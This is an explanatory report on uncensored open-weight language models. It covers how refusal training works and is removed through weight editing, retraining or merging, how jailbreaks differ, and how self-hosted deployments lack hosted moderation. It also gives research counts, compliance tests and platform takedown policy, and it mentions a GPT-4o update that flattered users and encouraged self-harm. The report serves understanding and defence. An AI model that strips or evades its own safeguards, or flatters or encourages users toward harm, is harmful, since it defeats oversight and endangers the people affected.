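# Uncensored open-weight language models on self-hosted servers: sensitive content, moderation and deployer liability

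## What a self-hosted language model is and where its content can be controlled

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Most people use one through a hosted chatbot such as ChatGPT, where the model runs on a company's computers and the company decides what it may produce and for whom. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model without a company making those decisions. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model generates its output. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

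Such a model is self-hosted when someone runs it on hardware they own or rent, with no model provider in between. The deployer is whoever runs the model and decides who may use it. Deployers have to decide what happens when a user asks for sensitive content, a decision that a chatbot company otherwise makes for them. Sensitive content is output that is illegal, harmful or restricted by age or policy, such as sexual material, hate, encouragement of self-harm or instructions for committing crimes. Most developers give their chat models refusal training, a later stage of training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. Uncensored models are open-weight models that someone has altered so that they seldom refuse. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with labels suggesting such changes.

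### The parts of a self-hosted model

One example of open-weight models is the pair that OpenAI released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger has about 117 billion weights. It reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088. At the common precision of 16 bits per weight, the model would take up roughly 218 GiB. Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, reduces the file to 60.8 GiB, small enough for a single 80 GB graphics processor. The smaller model runs on systems with 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have.

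A model's weights need serving software to load them, receive requests and return the generated text. The operator can also write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message (for instance, that the model is a customer-service assistant and should discuss nothing else). A chat template then joins the system prompt and the user's message into one text, with markers showing where each part begins and who is speaking. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Two models built from the same base can require different markers, and using the wrong ones drastically reduces performance.

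The system prompt is a weaker control than it may look, because it is just text at the top of the same sequence as the user's message and takes priority only as far as the model has been trained to give it priority. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on examples in which the two conflicted, with mixed results. In one test, the system message forbade a phrase unless a secret condition held, and the user tried to extract the phrase anyway. The larger model passed 78% of the time and the smaller 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of the same period.

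### One request, two routes

A list of popular shoplifting methods would help a shopkeeper and a thief about equally. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public rulebook for how its models should behave, says that when a shopkeeper asks for these methods, the model should list them without detailed instructions, and that a flat refusal is a mistake. If the user asks how to get away with shoplifting, the model should decline. OpenAI admits that this is not ideal, since a user can ask for the list and then use it to shoplift.

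Suppose the shopkeeper types the question into a hosted chatbot. The developer has already applied some controls. It chose what to leave out of the training data, though that matters little here. OpenAI's filters for gpt-oss, which it first built for its hosted model GPT-4o, target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, and it is hard to imagine a filter that would remove shoplifting from a model trained on ordinary text. The developer also trained the model to refuse some requests, and this refusal training will shape the answer.

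The user's account can then affect which limits apply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a hosted model that the company launched in September 2026, describes tighter limits for users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18, and a model that refuses more readily for users flagged as potentially high risk. An adult shopkeeper with an unremarkable history gets the ordinary limits. The company's server then adds its own system prompt before the question, and a request check, usually a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), can stop the message before the model answers. Otherwise, the model writes its reply, and its refusal training can lead it to decline. A response check may then examine the reply, often together with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on one system of this kind, reports that the system refused only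 0.05% of production traffic.

The company continues monitoring after the model replies. If the shopkeeper's next fifty questions concern one brand of security tag, the company can spot the pattern and act against the account. For cyber misuse, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, offline detection and threat disruption as successive layers. Refusals alone seem not to be enough. The same document reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around refusals, while its predecessor refused 59%.

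Now suppose a relative installs the smaller gpt-oss model on the shop's own computer. There is no account unless the relative sets up a login. The system prompt is whatever the relative writes, if anything, and no classifier checks the question. The effects of data filtering and refusal training are in the downloaded file, so the model behaves much as it would anywhere else and will probably list the usual methods. If the question had been a criminal one, refusal training would have been the only safeguard. In OpenAI's harder set of test conversations, both gpt-oss models did worst on non-violent illicit requests. The smaller one avoided unsafe output in 66% of cases, the same rate as o4-mini, but OpenAI can run further checks on o4-mini that the shop's computer doesn't have.

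Nobody at OpenAI learns that the exchange took place, either. The gpt-oss models also write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI deliberately left that reasoning unrestricted, so it can contain language that the company's safety policies would not allow in an answer. OpenAI tells developers to filter or summarise the reasoning before users see it, but on a self-hosted server somebody has to set that up.

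| Control | Hosted chatbot | Self-hosted copy | Travels with the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Shapes what the model knows | Same effect | Yes |
| Refusal training | Shapes every answer | Same effect until someone alters the weights | Yes |
| System prompt | The company writes it, sometimes with a business customer | The operator writes it, or leaves it out | No |
| Request check | The company runs it | Absent unless the operator adds one | No |
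| Response check | The company runs it | Absent unless the operator adds one | No |
| Account monitoring | The company sees use across accounts | Only such logins and logs as the operator keeps | No |

The hosting company can also undo a release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It can't do this with the larger gpt-oss model, which had over three million downloads a month when they wrote. Even if a repository takes the model down, the copies people already have keep working.

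Some developers also attach usage rules to the download, but these are at most formally binding and do not control use in practice. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes acceptable-use policies for such models as often missing or non-binding. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points to the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models despite a ban in their licence.

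Someone who runs an open-weight model on a server can moderate what other people send to it and receive from it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) argues that checks on inputs and outputs cannot constrain malicious users of open-weight models, because they have direct access to the model. This is true of whoever holds the weights, but not of people who reach the model only through someone else's server. If the relative turns the shop's model into a website for other shopkeepers, the relative can check every message in both directions, because those visitors have no access to the weights. OpenAI's model card warns that developers and enterprises will in some contexts need extra safeguards to replicate the protections of its hosted products. OpenAI has also released downloadable guard models, which label text as allowed or not under a policy that the operator supplies. TechInformed reports that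 the smaller one fits on a graphics processor with 16 GB of memory.

### Jailbreaks, altered weights and missing moderation

People use "uncensored" loosely for three situations that have different causes and call for different remedies.

In a jailbreak, a user words a prompt so that an unmodified model answers a request it would normally refuse, for example by framing the request as role-play. This doesn't change the weights, so the next user gets the same refusals as before. A hosting company that discovers the jailbreak can retrain the model or adjust its classifiers, but a self-hosted copy gets a fix only if its operator installs one.

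Changes to the weights are lasting. Someone can train the model further, or edit the weights directly, until it seldom refuses, and then share the result with people who have no skill in jailbreaking. Sokhansanj distinguishes this from jailbreaking, which takes skill and which providers may patch, whereas an uncensored model is designed to answer without restriction. Filtering the training data is harder to reverse than refusal training, because the model never learns the filtered material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that filtering is ten times more effective against malicious retraining than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken useful abilities. But Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering works for whole fields of science and engineering and does not durably control simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of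 harmful requests. For most sensitive content, the control inside the weights is therefore refusal training, which is also the easiest to remove.

Moderation on a server is separate from the model's weights. The shop's copy of gpt-oss had no outside checks but still had all its trained refusals. OpenAI, by contrast, removed the refusals to test how dangerous gpt-oss could become in the wrong hands. It rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts and kept the resulting "helpful-only" versions in-house. A deployer could likewise put an uncensored model behind strict request and response checks.

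*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) separates the cases by who is acting: the developer, the deployer, the end user or the fine-tuner, who retrains a model after its release. Roughly, users jailbreak models, fine-tuners alter weights, and deployers leave out moderation. Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes the controls inside the model, while controls outside it on a platform can persist. On a private machine, one person may be the deployer, fine-tuner and end user, and then the law is the only outside control that remains.

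### Kinds of sensitive content

Both the law and companies treat different kinds of sensitive content differently. Some material is illegal to produce. The clearest example is sexual images of real children, which are a crime almost everywhere, while the law on fictional or purely written depictions varies by country. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

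Other material is lawful but restricted, usually by age. An explicit story about two adults is legal for adults to read in many countries, but a service that shows it to a child may be breaking the law. Companies often restrict more than the law requires. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, but TechSpot reports that the company put the plan on hold indefinitely in spring 2026.

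Some output breaks a policy but no law. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids political messages that exploit the characteristics of a particular demographic group, although American campaigns routinely and lawfully target voters by group. The Model Spec's ranking of content is not a legal one. Its "prohibited" class, which no context can excuse, contains only sexual content involving minors. "Restricted" content, such as weapon-making instructions or private personal data, is allowed only when a user supplies the text and wants it translated, classified or otherwise transformed. Erotica and gore are acceptable in artistic, scientific or news contexts.

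A deployer who moves from a hosted service to a self-hosted model is no longer bound by the hosting company's policy. Any terms that come with the weights still apply, as does the law on illegal and age-restricted material. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests according to the developer's rules, whether or not the requests are legal. Someone who removes the refusals in order to write explicit fiction for adults may therefore also remove the ones that kept the model from producing something criminal.

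### Lawful reasons to want fewer refusals

Many people want a more compliant model for legitimate reasons. Novelists write about murder and sex, but under the October 2025 Model Spec, a hosted assistant asked for a steamy story should write a non-explicit one. Security researchers need to examine attacks to stop them, and OpenAI concedes in *Path to Astra* that its extra safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Builders of moderation systems need examples of hate and abuse to train their classifiers. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Huo Jingnan of NPR quotes a counterterrorism researcher who suggests that police might use a modified model to simulate possible attacks.

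Not all of these needs require altered weights. The Model Spec lets a hosted model classify or annotate abusive text that the user provides, which covers part of a moderation team's work but not writing new examples. OpenAI runs a separate access programme for defensive security work. For a novelist, an unaltered open-weight model may refuse rarely enough if the system prompt explains the project and there is no external filter. The case for an uncensored model is strongest when the work requires new material that refusal training directly targets, such as when simulating an attacker or generating abuse to train a filter. A deployer with that need can still restrict who uses the model and check its output.

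## How uncensored models are distributed and used

Several people usually handle an uncensored model before anyone uses it. A company such as Meta or Alibaba publishes an open-weight model that it has trained to refuse some requests. Someone downloads it, weakens or removes the refusals, and uploads the result to Hugging Face under a new name. Someone else quantizes that upload to fit on a laptop or an ordinary graphics card, and shares the smaller copy. The copy may then reach a registry such as Ollama's, from which serving software can fetch a model by name. Finally, a programmer builds an application on it, such as a role-play chatbot or a document summariser.

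Users may not know which model an application runs. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users that offered two uncensored models under invented names. The researchers identified the models from users' discussions.

Altering models and compressing them are mostly separate activities. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, counted at least 1,055 accounts that published altered models and at least 1,011 that published compressed copies. Only 24% of the accounts that altered models also redistributed them. The company saw no sign of coordination. People who compress models use ones that are already public, and some take requests from users. The largest such account had about 3,000 discussions on its request page. Another large account had converted more than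 26,000 models, a small part of which were uncensored.

Ordinary open-weight models are distributed the same way. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) describes a fast-growing layer of intermediaries who compress, retrain and repackage models for other people to use. Some developers make people log in before downloading a model, but *Uncensored AI in the Wild* points out that third parties who host a version of it don't necessarily require this.

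### Three censuses

Nobody keeps an official list of uncensored models, and Hugging Face hosts over two million models, too many to test them all. Three research teams have tried to count the uncensored ones using model names, descriptions and family relationships between models.

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for repositories whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered", excluding image generators. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories on 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million tracked downloads. Download figures were missing for 837 of the repositories. Together, the repositories made up less than half a percent of the site, and one popular unmodified model from Alibaba had 38.4 million downloads by itself. The search could also include models that still refuse requests, because one of its terms was "roleplay", which doesn't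 imply that anyone removed a refusal. It would also miss an uncensored model with a bland name and description.

Lin and colleagues tried to identify those models by tracing their ancestry. A model's description often lists the model it came from and the data its maker used for further training. If the parent model seldom refuses requests and the data contain harmful answers, the new model probably seldom refuses either. The researchers linked 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets in a graph, labelled 2,436 of the models from their descriptions, and trained a classifier to infer labels for the rest from their content and connections. In tests on the labelled models, the classifier was right about 99% of the time, compared with 74% for keyword matching. It classed 11,598 of the 17,104 models as uncensored. The team had mostly collected its candidates by searching for terms like "uncensored", so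 this two-thirds share can't be applied to open-weight models in general.

The team then ran 84 of the models it had classed as uncensored and reported that all of them were uncensored. On average, though, they answered 69% of harmful prompts without a stock refusal phrase, so the study's "uncensored" label includes models that still refuse fairly often.

10a Labs searched in English, Chinese and Japanese and collected everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. It gave the 17,727 candidates to OpenAI's GPT-5, which sorted them into originals, compressed copies, merged models, harmful datasets and false hits. The company counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies for January 2024 to early March 2026. It made only one automated pass and did not check the labels against human judgements, so GPT-5's error rate is unknown.

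| | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | September 2025 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| Total | 8,608 repositories | 11,598 models | 12,360 repositories, including 178 datasets |
| Compressed copies | 47.5% of repositories, going by their labels | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Base models that never had refusal training | Only if a keyword matched | Included | Excluded by definition |
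| Modified or uncensored models that the researchers ran | 20 | 84 | None reported |

### Why the counts differ

The 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues found include compressed copies, which the figure of 3,471 originals leaves out. Adding the copies that 10a Labs found brings its total to 11,635. The two totals are this close partly by luck, since the studies cover different periods and define their subject differently.

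In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues count a model as uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, whether or not it ever had them. This includes base models, which have been through the main training run but not refusal training. The most downloaded "uncensored" model in their study, with almost 20 million downloads, is the original Mistral 7B, exactly as the French company Mistral released it. The top ten also includes four older base models from the research group EleutherAI. Together these five models account for about 50 million downloads, more than Sokhansanj tracked for all 8,608 repositories. The paper's download totals are therefore not a reliable measure of how popular deliberately altered models are.

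Download totals don't show how many people use a model. Someone who rents a new cloud machine every week may download the same file each time. Longpre and colleagues found that raw counts are especially misleading for models from before 2023, because outdated software keeps downloading them automatically without anyone really using them. The EleutherAI models are that old, so their counts are probably inflated. Totals can also understate use, because a website can download a model once and serve it to thousands of people, and Hugging Face's counter doesn't include copies that people get elsewhere.

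Sokhansanj's count, in which compressed copies received only 10.1% of downloads, is probably too low. Sokhansanj inferred compression from names and tags without opening the files, and treated unlabelled repositories as full precision. The largest account in the same study served 21.5% of all downloads, and 10a Labs lists that account as the biggest publisher of compressed copies.

### Growth since removal became automatic

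Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how language models work internally. In November 2025 a free tool that automates the job came into wide use. 10a Labs estimates that people published about 89 original uncensored models a month over the previous 22 months and about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of accounts that had published at least one rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

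The tool probably didn't cause the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026, and the other 46% of the 338 a month is about 155, well above the old rate. Some of those may also have been made with the tool, since the company couldn't identify a specific tool for 38% of the originals. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR in a report carried by WYSU that uncensoring a model once took a senior data scientist and can now be done on a laptop costing about $400. NPR counted over 6,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face in May 2026, against about 600 in 2024. Abliterated models have had their weights edited directly to suppress refusals, so the count leaves out models uncensored by further training.

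According to 10a Labs, the share of new uncensored repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% by the second quarter of 2025 and has stayed near half since. The company attributes this to the wide use of Alibaba's Qwen models and found no sign that uploaders preferred the models because they were Chinese.

### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools 16% each. The company classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous. It had no category for harmless applications, although a program that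 uses an uncensored model to summarise documents may be harmless.

Lin and colleagues got a very different result from a smaller sample. Two security professionals read the code and descriptions of 229 GitHub applications, judged 14 of them (about 6%) to be malicious, and thought most had benign purposes. All 14 were role-play or storytelling applications that the researchers labelled "not safe for work". One imitated Hitler, but others may have been lawful entertainment for adults. The two teams disagree about both what counts as malicious and how common it is, so the 25% is best read as one company's automated judgement of how developers present their projects. It doesn't show that a quarter of people who use uncensored models use them maliciously.

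Most of these projects seem to have a small audience. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars (bookmarks from other users) in total, or roughly seven each. Websites may reach more people. Lin and colleagues started with 853 web services listed in AI directories and confirmed that 52 ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered role-play under the same "not safe for work" label and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Nearly half the sites used a model commercially in breach of its licence.

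Another 110 of the GitHub applications connect to the messaging service Telegram, where people with no technical skill can message the model as they would any other contact. Whoever runs such a bot is its deployer and could check its inputs and outputs, but none of the three censuses measured how many deployers do. The European watchdog AI Forensics found any moderation in only 3% of image tools on Hugging Face, as reported by Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

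Developers seem to choose models mainly by how easy they are to install. New applications on GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before the removal tool appeared and around the time Ollama's registry matured. Of the applications that 10a Labs found, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the applications use a single family of uncensored models, which Ollama offers by default. Most of the thousands of other available models require more work.

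### "Uncensored" as a selling point

Uploaders advertise the absence of refusals as a selling point. In the tags and descriptions that Lin and colleagues collected, they advertised 5,056 models as generally uncensored, 2,411 for sexual content and 413 for offensive cybersecurity (breaking into systems, whether for testing or for crime). A model can fall into more than one of these categories.

Some sellers quote a refusal rate as a product specification. 10a Labs describes a commercial AI service that commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known hobbyist and reported that the model refused 2.2% of the time. Other people then shared 73 compressed or converted copies on Hugging Face, so the company's paid product became available for free alongside hobbyists' models. On criminal forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that involved uncensored models. Most promoted applications, but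 in the others experienced users showed newcomers how to avoid paying for one.

A start-up launched a more openly commercial version in August 2026. *AI安全擔憂之際* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that the company had removed the refusals from a recent open-weight model by the Chinese company Z.ai and was selling the result for offensive cybersecurity, simulated attacks and the testing of AI agents. Its customers appear to be developers who find the safeguards on mainstream models excessive. Even this product won't write text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm. A deployer can therefore learn little from the label "uncensored" about which refusals remain, and sellers may measure their refusal rates on completely different sets of questions.

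The launch drew criticism. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, predicted a grey market for companies that want jailbroken models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that US companies were commercialising dangerous capabilities without oversight. The US government's voluntary framework for checking new models before release does not cover open-weight ones, as 商傳媒 notes.

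### What the hosting platforms allow

Hugging Face's rules matter most. Its content policy dates from April 2025 and was still in place in August 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The policy bans sexual content involving minors, non-consensual sexual content and the exposure of private information, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. People who upload something that could help others produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material must first take steps to reduce that risk. Hugging Face can remove content, suspend accounts or use a milder measure it calls unranking. It can also moderate other material case by case.

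For uncensored text models, the most relevant clause bans content designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. But someone who strips out a model's safeguards hasn't necessarily designed it for any of those things, as Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Lin and colleagues treat uploading uncensored models in general as a breach of the policy, which seems to go further than its wording.

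Hugging Face says in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that it built its approach around consent, both to what users see and to how people's identities are represented. This works well for a fake nude image of a real person, but it is less helpful for a model that will explain how to break into a server, because the user has consented to seeing the output and the victim doesn't appear in it.

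Enforcement on Hugging Face depends heavily on complaints. According to the site's *Moderation* page, a user who reports a repository has to give a reason, and the report opens a public discussion. Lin and colleagues found a "not for all audiences" mark on only 16.5% of the models they classed as uncensored. In October 2026, Hugging Face took down a model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered other unrestricted models there, one of which required users to accept a page of conditions. Other accounts were openly marketing models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest.

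Outside pressure on Hugging Face has so far focused on images. In July 2026, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to the company about AI Forensics' finding that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing tools readily undressed a woman in a photograph (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Australia's online safety regulator notes on the eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face* page that the company says it removes models that break its rules, but that people have still reported harmful uploads. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face gives these decisions to a much larger company with more to lose from a scandal, though it is too early to tell whether the rules will become stricter.

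### What a takedown can achieve

Deleting an original uncensored model from Hugging Face does not delete the copies other people have made of it, and no platform can delete a file from someone's own computer. According to 10a Labs, there are an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original. Popular models have many more, and one account's 192 originals led to around 1,800 copies. These copies are on other accounts, in other formats and sometimes in Ollama's registry, which Hugging Face does not control. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other platforms. They found 1,670 on China's ModelScope, even though, as Sokhansanj notes, the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there.

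The people who make copies are easier to target. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, and the largest alone produced 36%. Removing these accounts would eliminate far more listings than pursuing a thousand uploaders, most of whom have published only one model. One of the three disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies, after 10a Labs had collected the data. 10a Labs maintains that those copies still exist downstream, but it doesn't report how many it could still find, which would have helped test its argument.

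Such removals are unlikely to have a permanent effect. Compressing a model is routine and largely automated, so another account could do it again as long as somebody still has the original. Image models offer a precedent. When the sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people, users organised on the chat service Discord to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that files then moved to Hugging Face. Targeting the big accounts would also take down many ordinary models, since some of these accounts convert whatever people ask for.

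Still, takedowns can make uncensored models less convenient to obtain, which seems to matter a good deal. If most developers use whatever the registry offers by default, removing one model family from one registry might affect more applications than deleting hundreds of obscure repositories. It would do little to stop determined users, who can look elsewhere or remove a model's refusals themselves.

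### Should anyone be able to download them?

In the NPR report, the developer of a popular removal tool says that AI processes and retrieves information like a search engine, and that criminals will use it because they use tools in general. The developer objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable for everyone, and finds the resulting intellectual climate stifling. The developer also told NPR that if only governments and large companies have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". Schwartz, whose business is AI security, agrees that such models have legitimate uses, including catching criminals.

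Samuel Hunter, a researcher at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre that the US Department of Homeland Security supports, worries less about the information than about encouragement. In WYSU's version of the report, Hunter describes altered models responding cheerfully to a plan to build a bomb, and imagines the effect on a person with no other social contact. This is a good reply to the search-engine comparison, because a search engine may return a dangerous page but doesn't praise the user for asking or discuss the plan for hours.

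Nobody knows how often this happens, because conversations on private machines can't be monitored. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that NPR cites, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives for an attack in the United States. Schwartz's company, Alice, found that a user on a cybercrime forum had recommended a removal tool to another who wanted help with scam calls. These cases show that people with bad intentions are interested in uncensored models, but not how much the models helped or whether a search engine or a jailbroken chatbot would have worked as well.

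Part of the disagreement is about skilled and unskilled users. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, concedes to Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he sees distributing finished models on a mass scale as different. The figures on applications support him, since even programmers mostly take the easiest option. His concession also weakens the argument about power, at least as an objection to takedowns. If a hosting site refused to carry altered models, anyone with an open-weight model and some patience could still make one at home, so unrestricted AI wouldn't be limited to the powerful.

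A ban on the removal tools or on open weights themselves would affect lawful users much more. The stakes also rise as the models improve. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that several of the cyber versions on Hugging Face are based on, wrote a working exploit for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, so security teams can use the closed models to find and patch flaws first. How much this helps depends on how quickly people install the patches.

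Andrew Arditi, whose research helped to establish how directly editing a model removes its refusals, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn" over whether platforms should host the altered models. The developer of the removal tool does not share these doubts and is already working to keep the tool available in case Hugging Face and similar sites remove the models.

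## How refusal is trained into the weights and whether it survives modification

Removing a model's refusals takes little work because refusal training leaves most of the model unchanged. A developer first trains the model on trillions of tokens of text, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. The model can then continue a recipe, a love scene or an account of how burglars open locks, since ordinary text includes all three. Refusal training comes later and teaches the model when to refuse to write something it could write.

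In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare possible answers, and a second model learns from their choices to score new answers. The developer then adjusts the chat model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. If people consistently choose a polite refusal over instructions for making a drug, the refusal becomes the more likely reply. Another method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the weights directly from the preferred and rejected answers, without a scoring model. Neither method deletes the information about making the drug from the model.

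Refusal also seems to depend on a small part of what happens inside the model. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, draws on two earlier findings. The first is that refusal depends largely on the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that has started to comply tends to continue. The second is that refusal depends on a single direction, or pattern, in the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes and generates text. Roughly, the model refuses when this pattern is strong and answers when it is absent.

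This fits research on later training in general. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, who found that such training rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and a little further training can restore the hidden abilities.

People remove refusals by retraining a model, editing its weights directly or merging it with another model that already complies. They don't have to teach the model anything about the forbidden subjects, which keeps the cost low. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 with 2024 technology.

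### How often altered models comply

Most tests of altered models use copies the researchers made themselves. Sokhansanj instead tested 20 altered models available on Hugging Face, along with five unaltered ones. The 20 came from the main model families, and Sokhansanj favoured large, recent models that would still run on good consumer hardware.

Sokhansanj gave each model 50 unsafe requests, after revising by hand drafts written by the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The requests were for criminal instructions, prejudiced arguments, misinformation and help in breaking European or Chinese rules. All but three were worded plainly, with no attempt to get around refusals. Sokhansanj avoided the well-known sets of test questions because the people who altered the models might have trained the models on them.

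On average, the altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered models. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as a script for a fraud, rose from almost zero to more than 75%. It rose least for prejudiced content, perhaps because the people who remove refusals care less about those requests. Size made little visible difference. Some altered models with 14 billion weights complied as often as ones with 70 billion, and the second most compliant model was a quantized copy.

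The control group had only five models, and one of them, a 14-billion-weight model from DeepSeek, complied with 39% of the requests without any alteration. The other four averaged about 14%. Most of the 20 altered models had no unaltered original among the controls, so the 61-point gap reflects differences between model families as well as the removal of refusals. The result on size has the same weakness, because the large and small models also differed in family and in how people had altered them.

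Another problem is that some requests counted as unsafe only because they broke Chinese rules, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence. A European model that writes the poem is still behaving as its developer intended. Requests like this probably raised the unaltered models' scores, so the difference between altered and unaltered models on content that most countries would call harmful may be larger than the averages suggest.

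Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to judge the replies, after comparing five AI judges with a human reading of 300 of them. GPT-5 agreed with the human on whether a reply complied in 99.7% of cases, and the worst judge agreed in 68.3%. The human was Sokhansanj, who had also edited the requests and written the categories, so the high agreement shows that GPT-5 could reproduce one person's judgement. A second annotator might have judged some replies differently. In Kaya's study, a smaller AI judge and a human agreed on only 78% to 90% of replies, and they often disagreed about answers that opened like a refusal and then began to help.

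None of this could plausibly produce a gap of 61 points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the second-best judge, agreed with Sokhansanj on compliance in 97.3% of cases, so using a different judge would probably change the averages by only a few points. The test is good evidence that altered models comply far more often than ordinary ones, but weaker evidence for the exact figures. On average, even the altered models refused or failed a fifth of the requests.

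### What removal costs in general ability

Sokhansanj concludes that removing refusals does not require giving up capability. The test supports this only indirectly, because it did not measure general ability, and a model can still write fluently after becoming worse at arithmetic or law. The altered models produced nonsense in 2.6% of replies and errors in another 0.6%, while the unaltered models produced no errors.

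In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how harmful models can become through tampering while keeping most of their ability. They tried nine kinds of tampering, including retraining on harmless data, on each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. For each combination of model and method, they made 40 attempts with different settings and picked the most harmful version whose score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, had fallen by no more than a tenth. Their harm scale, from 0 to 1, rewards answers for being specific and convincing as well as compliant, so a model that agrees to help but then writes nonsense scores low.

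All 21 models reached at least 0.74 within that limit, and the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller trials suggested that larger models are no safer. A Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 after harmful retraining, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight Llama model.

When the researchers ignored the limit on lost ability and maximised only the harm score, one Qwen model's exam result fell from 59% to 18%. Removing refusal carelessly can therefore ruin a model, but someone who tries several versions and keeps the best can avoid most of the damage. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI's altered copy of the larger gpt-oss model refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts and kept its scores on ability benchmarks.

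These were skilled teams trying to get the best result they could. The thousands of altered models on Hugging Face come from people whose skills vary widely, and neither study measured how much ability those models lost. A deployer who wants to use one for lawful work would have to compare it with the original on that work.

Retraining can also weaken refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that retraining on harmless data made models more harmful, though much less so than deliberate tampering. For one 8-billion-weight Llama model, the harm score averaged 0.35 after harmless retraining and 0.85 after malicious retraining. A company may therefore weaken a model's refusals just by retraining it on the company's own support tickets.

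### Whether compression weakens refusal

Many self-hosted models are quantized copies, often made by someone other than the developer. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of values (16 at 4 bits), which changes almost every weight slightly. These changes aren't designed to alter refusal, but they can affect it. Recent studies disagree about the size and even the direction of the effect.

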